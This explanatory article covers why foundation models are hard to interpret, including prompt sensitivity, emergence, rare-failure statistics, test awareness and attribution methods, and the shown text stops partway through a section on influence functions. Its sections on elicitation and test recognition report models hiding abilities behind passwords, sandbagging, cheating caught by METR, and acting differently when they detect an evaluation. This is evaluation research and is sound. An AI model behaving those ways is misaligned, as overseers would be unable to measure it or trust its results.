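# Why foundation models are harder to interpret than earlier neural networks

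## What does it mean to interpret a neural network, and what did foundation models change?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Interpretability is the effort to understand what such a program has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the difficulty of doing this to the way people build networks. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so there is no design document to consult when training ends.

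Researchers were already looking inside small networks in the 1980s, but networks have changed since then, most sharply from about 2018. Through most of the 2010s, a typical network was task-specific, meaning it learned one job, such as classifying images, from data that people had labelled for that job. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, named the newer kind "foundation models". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, usually without labels, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. Adaptation can mean further training or just writing a suitable prompt. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models.

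Many researchers think foundation models are harder to interpret than earlier neural networks. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one wants to know about a network and what the network contains.

### The parts of a network

A neuron, the basic unit, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. One common function replaces any negative total with zero:

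a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4, the neuron outputs 2. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the numbers that neurons output, called activations, change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

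Most language models today are transformers, which connect their layers in a particular way. A transformer first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds something to that vector. If h is the vector as it arrives at a layer, the layer does two things to it:

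h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step copies information from one token's position to another's, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step applies a bank of neurons like the one above to each token separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

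Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so researchers can study what a single layer contributed. Other properties make the stream harder to interpret. It has no natural coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically, so the 500th number in the vector need not mean anything on its own. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

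In some newer designs, the plain running sum is only an approximation of the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the residual stream is several vectors wide and each layer remixes those vectors before adding its own output.

### An image classifier beside a language model

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won the image classification contest of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its construction layer by layer. A convenient modern counterpart is the largest of the six language models that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), because the team documented it unusually fully. Much larger models are available to download, such as Kimi K3, from July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion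 parameters according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

| | InceptionV1 | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Task-specific network | Foundation model |
| Training data | About 1.2 million images, each with one correct category | 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code, then about 1.9 trillion more, before post-training |
| Main training task | Name the category | Predict the next token |
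| Output | Scores for 1,000 categories | Probabilities for 250,624 tokens, once per token written |
| Tasks | One | No fixed list |
| Layers | 22 | 61 |
| Parameters | About 6.8 million | About 379 billion |
| Neurons | About 10,000 | About 20 million |

K2-Horizon's neuron count can be calculated from its published dimensions. In 58 of its layers, the MLP consists of 193 separate blocks, called experts, with 1,792 neurons each. The first three layers have 16,384 neurons each. The model uses only nine experts per layer for any given token, so each token involves roughly a million neurons.

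In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues opened a series of articles in the online journal Distill by proposing to try to understand every neuron in InceptionV1. They considered 10,000 neurons a lot, but manageable for a group. At ten minutes per neuron, the job would take one person about a working year. At the same pace, K2-Horizon would take about two thousand working years. Software can do some of this work, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to understand.

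The difference in outputs may matter more than the difference in size. InceptionV1 has a thousand possible answers, few enough for a person to read them all. A two-token reply from K2-Horizon is one of about 63 billion possibilities, and replies run to thousands of tokens. InceptionV1's purpose is also clear from its training task, classifying images, while K2-Horizon's is not, because a model that predicts the next token well enough can also translate, write programs and do arithmetic.

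Foundation models built on earlier practice. Bommasani and colleagues point out that researchers had been retraining ImageNet networks for other tasks for at least a decade, and Szegedy and colleagues added a layer to InceptionV1 partly to make that easy. The cost of labelling data limited this practice. Training on raw text removed that limit because the correct answer, the next word, is already in the text.

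The older network was not transparent either, so any comparison with foundation models is one of degree. Its designers wrote in 2014 that it was "still questionable" whether its quality came from the principles that guided its construction. Task-specific networks could also respond very differently to two inputs that look alike to a person, or do worse on one group of people than on another.

### What, why and how

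The interpretability section of the Stanford report separates three levels of understanding, adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr. Knowing *what* a model does means knowing its behaviour, which one can study without looking inside the model. Knowing *why* it gave some output means finding the causes in the data, either in the input or in the training examples. Knowing *how* it does something means knowing its mechanism, the internal representations and computations that produce the behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate all three with GPT-3's ability to add.

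*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers had not trained it specifically for arithmetic, but they tested it on problems written in ordinary language, sometimes with a few worked examples in the prompt. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that with examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions. Without examples, it got 76.9% of two-digit additions right.

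The scores show fairly precisely *what* GPT-3 does under these conditions, but they give only limited evidence about whether it is actually adding. If it followed the schoolbook method and slipped at a constant rate per digit, then given its 80.4% on three-digit sums, we would expect about 70% on five-digit sums. It scores 9.3%, so that explanation is wrong. Many others fit, and we can't tell from the scores which is right. Longer sums may be rarer in the training text, GPT-3 may split long numbers into awkward tokens, or it may have a method that works only for short numbers.

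To check whether GPT-3 got sums right because it had seen them before, OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their three-digit test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found few matches. This counts against simple recall of those exact strings, but the training data could still influence the answers in other ways. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that language models do significantly better at arithmetic on numbers that appear more often in their training data, so frequency is part of the reason models get some sums right.

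Knowing exactly which training examples mattered would still not reveal how the model gets its answer. It could do better on common numbers because it had stored a table of answers, or because it used a real procedure for adding that relied on better internal representations of the numbers that appeared most often in training. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that the parts of the prompt that most affect the answer are not necessarily the two numbers.

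The most instructive evidence about *how* networks compute their answers comes from much smaller networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) is about networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found networks that represent each number as an angle and add the angles. Networks with a similar structure often used a different procedure based on the midpoint between two positions on the circle, and some used even stranger procedures. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one procedure to the other. Both procedures give correct sums, so a perfect score doesn't show which one a network uses.

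Researchers dispute how different the two procedures are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the "pizza" networks and found that its neurons, like those of a "clock" network, form clusters that together carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On this account, the networks differ in their details but share an algorithm at a higher level of description. Both findings can be true, so an explanation of a network's mechanism is incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

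Full-sized language models give less tidy results. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, had not learned general rules for ordinary addition. The researchers had chosen arithmetic because they expected a model that does it well to have learned such rules. None of these networks is GPT-3, so they show what kinds of answer are possible but not which method GPT-3 uses.

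Knowing how a model performs one task can help researchers predict how it will behave on others. If they knew the mechanism by which GPT-3 adds, they could check whether it uses the same mechanism to solve a word problem about apples and prices. If it did, they would have grounds to expect sensible answers to word problems they had not tried, and to predict which parts of the question matter. Being able to make such predictions is the main reason people study mechanisms despite the effort involved.

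### Known arithmetic, hidden meaning

Anyone with a large model's parameters can compute every activation for any input. DeepSeek's engineers even wrote software that makes the calculations in *DeepSeek-V4* reproducible to the last bit between training and use. But these calculations don't show what the activations mean. In the small example above, we can calculate that the neuron's output is 2 without knowing whether that 2 marks a curved edge, a French verb or several unrelated things at once. A large model has millions of such values to interpret, and we also have to work out how they combine.

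This failure to understand a model despite full access to its parameters is called technical opacity. Institutional opacity is a separate problem that needs a different solution. It arises when a model's owner withholds the parameters, training data or documentation that outsiders need to examine the model. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-3 as an online service but did not release its parameters. Outsiders could test its arithmetic, but they could not look for the mechanism behind it or repeat the search of the training data.

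K2-Horizon helps to separate institutional opacity from the difficulty of interpreting the network itself. Its makers released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (saved copies, most of them from partway through training), the training logs and the code, which leaves very little institutional opacity. They note that even developers who publish a model's parameters rarely release the data and the decisions behind it. The release does not make the model's 20 million neurons easier to read, but it lets researchers trace a behaviour back through the data and see when it appeared. This tracing has a new kind of gap, because about 10 trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, meaning that software generated the text.

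A company could also understand its own model fairly well and tell nobody. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues worried that because many interpretability methods assume access to a model's parameters, progress with them can concentrate knowledge among those who already own the models. They asked researchers to consider whether their work was making models interpretable to everyone or only to researchers and owners.

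### Why foundation models might be harder

The Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues gives several reasons to expect foundation models to be harder to interpret than task-specific networks. Foundation models learn from vast and mixed data and pick up abilities that nobody planned, so it is hard even to list what they can do. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. An explanation of one answer may not apply to a similar input, let alone another task, particularly if the model uses many mechanisms rather than one. The number of possible internal representations is enormous, and existing methods, mostly built for task-specific models, often capture only a small part of them. A language model can also generate a fluent but wrong explanation of its own behaviour. And the organisations that own the largest models control who may examine their internals. These claims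 are plausible, but in 2021 they were largely arguments from the nature of the models, backed by single examples. The report did not compare a foundation model with an older network to show that it was harder to interpret.

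## Why is it hard to say even what a foundation model can do?

Behaviour seems the easiest of the three levels of understanding to study, because it only requires sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. This works fairly well for an image classifier, which has only one task and one way to pose it. The ImageNet challenge that InceptionV1 won came with 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 categories, and the share that a network labels correctly is a good measure of what its designers cared about. However, a network that does well on photographs from the web may still do badly on photographs taken at night.

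A language model has no fixed list of tasks, because its users keep thinking of new ones. An image classifier answers the same question about every image, while users can ask a language model for completely unrelated things, in prompts of any length up to the model's limit. The number of possible inputs doesn't really explain the difference, since a small photograph has vastly more possible versions than the roughly 10⁵⁴ ten-token prompts that K2-Horizon's vocabulary allows. Each task can also take many forms. Someone who wants a sentence translated can ask a question, give an order, show three translated examples, or paste in half of a bilingual document and let the model continue. A test score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, a scoring rule and whatever tools the tester supplied.

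Testing needs no access to parameters or activations, so outsiders can test a model whose owner publishes nothing about it. It also measures the behavior users will encounter. One success can show that a model has an ability, as long as the model didn't find the answer in its training data. But testing gives much weaker evidence that a model can't do something or never will, which is often what people deciding whether to release a model most want to know.

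### The same question in other words

Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, made an early measurement of how much prompts matter. They gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to about 93%.

Later models are steadier on average but still erratic on individual questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. They turned off the random choice of tokens, so any change in the answer had to come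 from the wording.

| Model and benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority of wordings | Majority differs from original | Wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

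GPT-4.1's result changed on 14% of the questions in SimpleQA, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its overall score moved by only a tenth of a point.

Some of this instability matters less than it appears to in the table. On the factual benchmarks, graders marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers a question wrongly in one wording and declines to answer it in another counts as inconsistent. Qwen 3 1.7B got about 1% of SimpleQA right, but its grade changed with the wording on 47% of the questions. Most of those changes must be between incorrect and not attempted.

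A different doubt about the mathematics results is that faulty paraphrases may have changed some of the problems. Averaged over all wordings, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the two largest Qwen 3 models each lose four to six points on GSM8K, but they recover most of the loss when only the majority answer is counted. Harder wordings could explain this pattern, but so could a small number of faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of the pairs they examined, so some faulty paraphrases may remain, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

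Scoring can create instability too. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring rules, which often mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. When a language model graded the answers, scores varied much less between templates. This fits reasonably well with the newer results from Faghih and colleagues, who also found only modest changes in overall accuracy, but larger changes in the answers to individual questions.

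Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and writing out long reasoning before the answer also improved consistency. Today's strongest models are probably more consistent than the ones in the table, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. But a benchmark average is better for comparing models than for predicting whether a model will get a particular question right. Even a correct answer last month doesn't guarantee a correct one now, because updates can make a model fail on inputs it used to handle, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

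### Abilities that appear suddenly

Developers also want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they build it. GPT-3's arithmetic became a standard example of why this is difficult. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt's response to the Stanford report, points out that the ability appeared over only a 30-fold increase in model size. Steinhardt used "emergence" to mean a change in kind that comes from a change in quantity, as when ice melts, and worried that abilities such as hacking could emerge too quickly for institutions to react.

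*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Wei and colleagues collected many examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores were close to zero for the smaller versions of GPT-3 and began to rise at about 13 billion parameters.

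Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and it earns credit only if all five are right. If the digits are independent, its score is

score = p⁵

As p rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The model improves steadily, but on a graph the ability seems to appear suddenly. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They produced apparent emergence in image networks too by choosing harsh scoring rules, so the effect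 isn't limited to language models.

Scoring explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted models' scores against how well they predict text instead of against their size. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules.

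Much of the remaining disagreement is about which measure matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with four of five digits right, so a jump in exact answers is real in practice even if per-digit accuracy improves smoothly. Developers can use the smoother measure as a warning, but only if they choose it before the jump. Researchers also look inside models during training for signs that precede a jump, which Barez and colleagues cover in part of their survey. Neither approach helps much with an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

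### Failed tests and missing abilities

GPT-3 did better at two-digit addition when the prompt included worked examples. Its parameters were the same either way, so the lower score without examples was due to the prompt, not a missing ability. Evaluators call getting a model to show what it can do "elicitation". They can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or they haven't found out how to elicit it.

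The paraphrase experiment gives some idea of how common poor elicitation is. Models often failed a question in its original wording but answered it correctly in another. In some cases, counting a question as solved if any wording worked would raise a model's score by 30 percentage points. Faghih and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Part of the gain is probably luck, since a model with a one-in-five chance on each of six wordings would get at least one right 74% of the time if the attempts were independent. Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions, and six then got more questions right. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions, so its improvement seems to come more from extra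 guessing than from recovered knowledge.

Testers can also supply tools, allow more time, or train the model a little further on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tried further training on models they had trained to hide their abilities, behaving like weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test on a company's model, because it requires changing the parameters.

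A model could also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to consider this when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that sandbagging was unlikely, and caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's conclusion about the model's abilities therefore rested partly on information that only OpenAI could give.

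### Rare failures among a billion uses

Suppose testers run n independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but to lower that limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day.

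The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier, but its rare failures are wrong labels from a known list, so engineers can plan for them. In a rare failure, a general model might produce working instructions for a poison or a command that deletes a customer's files.

Real tests seldom meet the assumptions behind the formula, and the errors mostly make a model look safer than it is. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the effective sample is 100 and the limit rises to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles. Testers also assume that their prompts resemble the ones users will send, but people who want to misuse a model deliberately send different ones, rewording a request until something works. And if the developer updates the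 model, the old results may no longer apply.

Jones and colleagues learn more from a small sample of queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. A query that produces a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if the model answered it a thousand times. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

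The forecast depends on the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the number of queries on the other axis. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set. In a made-up example, the worst query in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of causing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

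Researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and using small samples to predict the worst queries in large ones. Across models from Anthropic's Claude family, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they falsely reassure developers. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two listed options may not match how it would act.

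The largest samples in these experiments were up to about a thousand times the size of the small ones. A billion uses is 100,000 times as many as 10,000 tests, so predicting that far ahead would mean extending the line well past the range Jones and colleagues checked. They also drew both sets of queries from the same source and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. Searching deliberately for prompts that trigger a failure avoids some of this guesswork, but they point out that a search can find prompts too unusual ever to come up in practice and can miss dangerous ones among the kinds of prompt it doesn't cover.

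### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. An image classifier has no obvious way to treat a test image differently, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about benchmarks, and test prompts often resemble them. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, it could behave better than usual. It could also behave worse if it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

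In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from each, and asked which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

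Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models, newer tests and more varied examples of real use. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ. As with any other ability, measured evaluation awareness also depends on how it is elicited. A fixed set of questions that worked well on one model could perform near chance on others, so Li and colleagues picked questions separately for each model.

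They also found a flaw in how researchers had been measuring models' ability to recognise tests. Every judging model was more likely to take a transcript for real use if a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Models that appear to recognise a test may therefore be responding partly to writing style. The researchers partly corrected for this, but their real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic.

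A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. There is separate evidence that some models do notice. Li and colleagues cite the safety lab Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Counting such remarks can miss many cases, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

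Researchers with white-box access can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, instead of asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the residual streams of six models could tell test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Stronger evidence comes from several experiments, also cited by Li and colleagues, in which changing the activations linked to evaluation awareness also changed the models' safety-related behaviour. For those models, at least, recognising a test affects the result. Ten thousand tests without a failure would then put an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts that the model takes for tests.

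### Tests that run out

As models improve, they also outgrow tests faster than people can write harder ones. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, illustrates this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to models.

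A task suite can measure models' abilities only while it contains tasks that they fail. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains that the model had nearly exhausted the suite, leaving few tasks that could distinguish one level of ability from another.

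Longer tasks cost more to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testers often have to estimate how long the longest tasks take people instead of timing them, which makes the horizons less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

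Time horizons are also an uneven measure of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

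METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities that matter most for AI research, which are "getting harder to measure" according to the rest of its title.

There is disagreement about how far such results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations infer horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks, and the companies measured different work, so the ratios don't isolate a single cause. But they suggest that the length of task a model can finish on a clean benchmark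 may be a very poor guide to what it can finish in an office.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and have no answer key. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need expert graders, and grading will become harder if models start to produce work that the experts could not have done themselves.

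## Can we find out why a model gave a particular answer?

Testing shows what a model tends to do, but someone who has to act on a single answer usually wants to know what led to it. Researchers can look for the cause in the prompt or the training data. They can also ask a language model why it gave the answer, which they couldn't do with an image classifier.

### Causes in the input

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one input changes. Training software already calculates gradients for a network's parameters, and it can calculate them for the inputs in the same way. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014) did this with image classifiers. They calculated the gradient of a category's score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel and drew the result as a picture called a saliency map. The brightest pixels were those whose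 values affected the score most. Making a saliency map takes only about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

Gradients can be misleading because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 4). At inputs 2 and 3 it outputs 2, and its gradients are 0.5 and −1, so a tiny change in the second input has twice the effect of the same change in the first. If we raise the second input to 6, the total falls to −1, the neuron outputs 0, and both gradients are zero. A saliency map would then mark both inputs as unimportant, although raising the second input switched the neuron off.

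Some saliency maps look convincing without explaining anything about the network. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed. Those maps picked out the edges of the object whatever the network had learned.

Shapley values measure the effect of removing an input altogether. The economist Lloyd Shapley invented them in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them popular in machine learning. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

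φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what input i adds to the inputs in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. In other words, we add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output moves when i arrives, and take the average.

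Suppose a model scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). It gives "not good" 0.1, an empty review 0.5, "good" alone 0.9 and "not" alone 0.4. Adding "good" to the empty review raises the score by 0.4, and adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.3. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of these two changes, 0.05. The value for "not", calculated the same way, is −0.45. The two values add up exactly to the change from 0.5 to 0.1, which is one of the method's attractions. But "good" appears to have almost no effect, when it actually has two large effects that nearly cancel out.

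The number of model runs needed doubles with each added input. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, and each needs its own run. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, so software tries a random sample of token orders instead. Even 200 random orders would take 200,000 runs for that prompt. Treating each sentence as one input takes far fewer runs, but then we can't tell which word in the sentence mattered.

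It is also unclear what should count as removing a word from a prompt. A prompt with random gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may reveal little about how it processed the original.

These difficulties apply to any network, but a long written answer adds others. An image classifier gives a score for each category, and we can explain the score for "dog". A written answer has no obvious score, so whoever wants the explanation has to choose one. A natural choice is the log probability of the exact text:

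log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

This treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so the attribution partly explains the phrasing. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has already written. If a reply begins with "No", most of what follows may depend on that word, and an attribution for the 200th token will point mainly to the model's own text. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, scoring every prompt token against every reply token gives half a million numbers to interpret. It often helps to ask a narrower question, such as why the model wrote "refuse" rather than "approve" when it gave its decision. There is then only a single score to explain, but the rest of the reply is ignored.

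Even a correct attribution explains only one answer to one input. A paraphrase can change the answer, as Faghih and colleagues found, and the words that mattered in one version may not appear in another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) also proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley values and a popular gradient method can do no better than guessing at basic questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

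Attributions are still useful for deciding what to test. If an attribution highlights the applicant's name in a hiring prompt, someone can change the name and see whether the answer changes. The result doesn't depend on whether the attribution was right.

### Causes in the training data

How a model responds to a prompt depends on its training data. The direct way to find out whether a training example affected an answer is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the answers. For a large model, even one such test would be extremely expensive, and there are billions of examples to test. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics to deep learning, estimate the result without retraining.

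Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on an answer z′:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's prediction error and ∇L is its gradient, which has one number per parameter. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient on z shows how that example was changing the parameters. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training error curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the parameters would move if z were removed, which is further in directions where the rest of the data constrain them less. Multiplying by the gradient on z′ converts that movement into a change in the model's error on the answer. A high positive score means that without z the model would have been less likely to give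 this answer.

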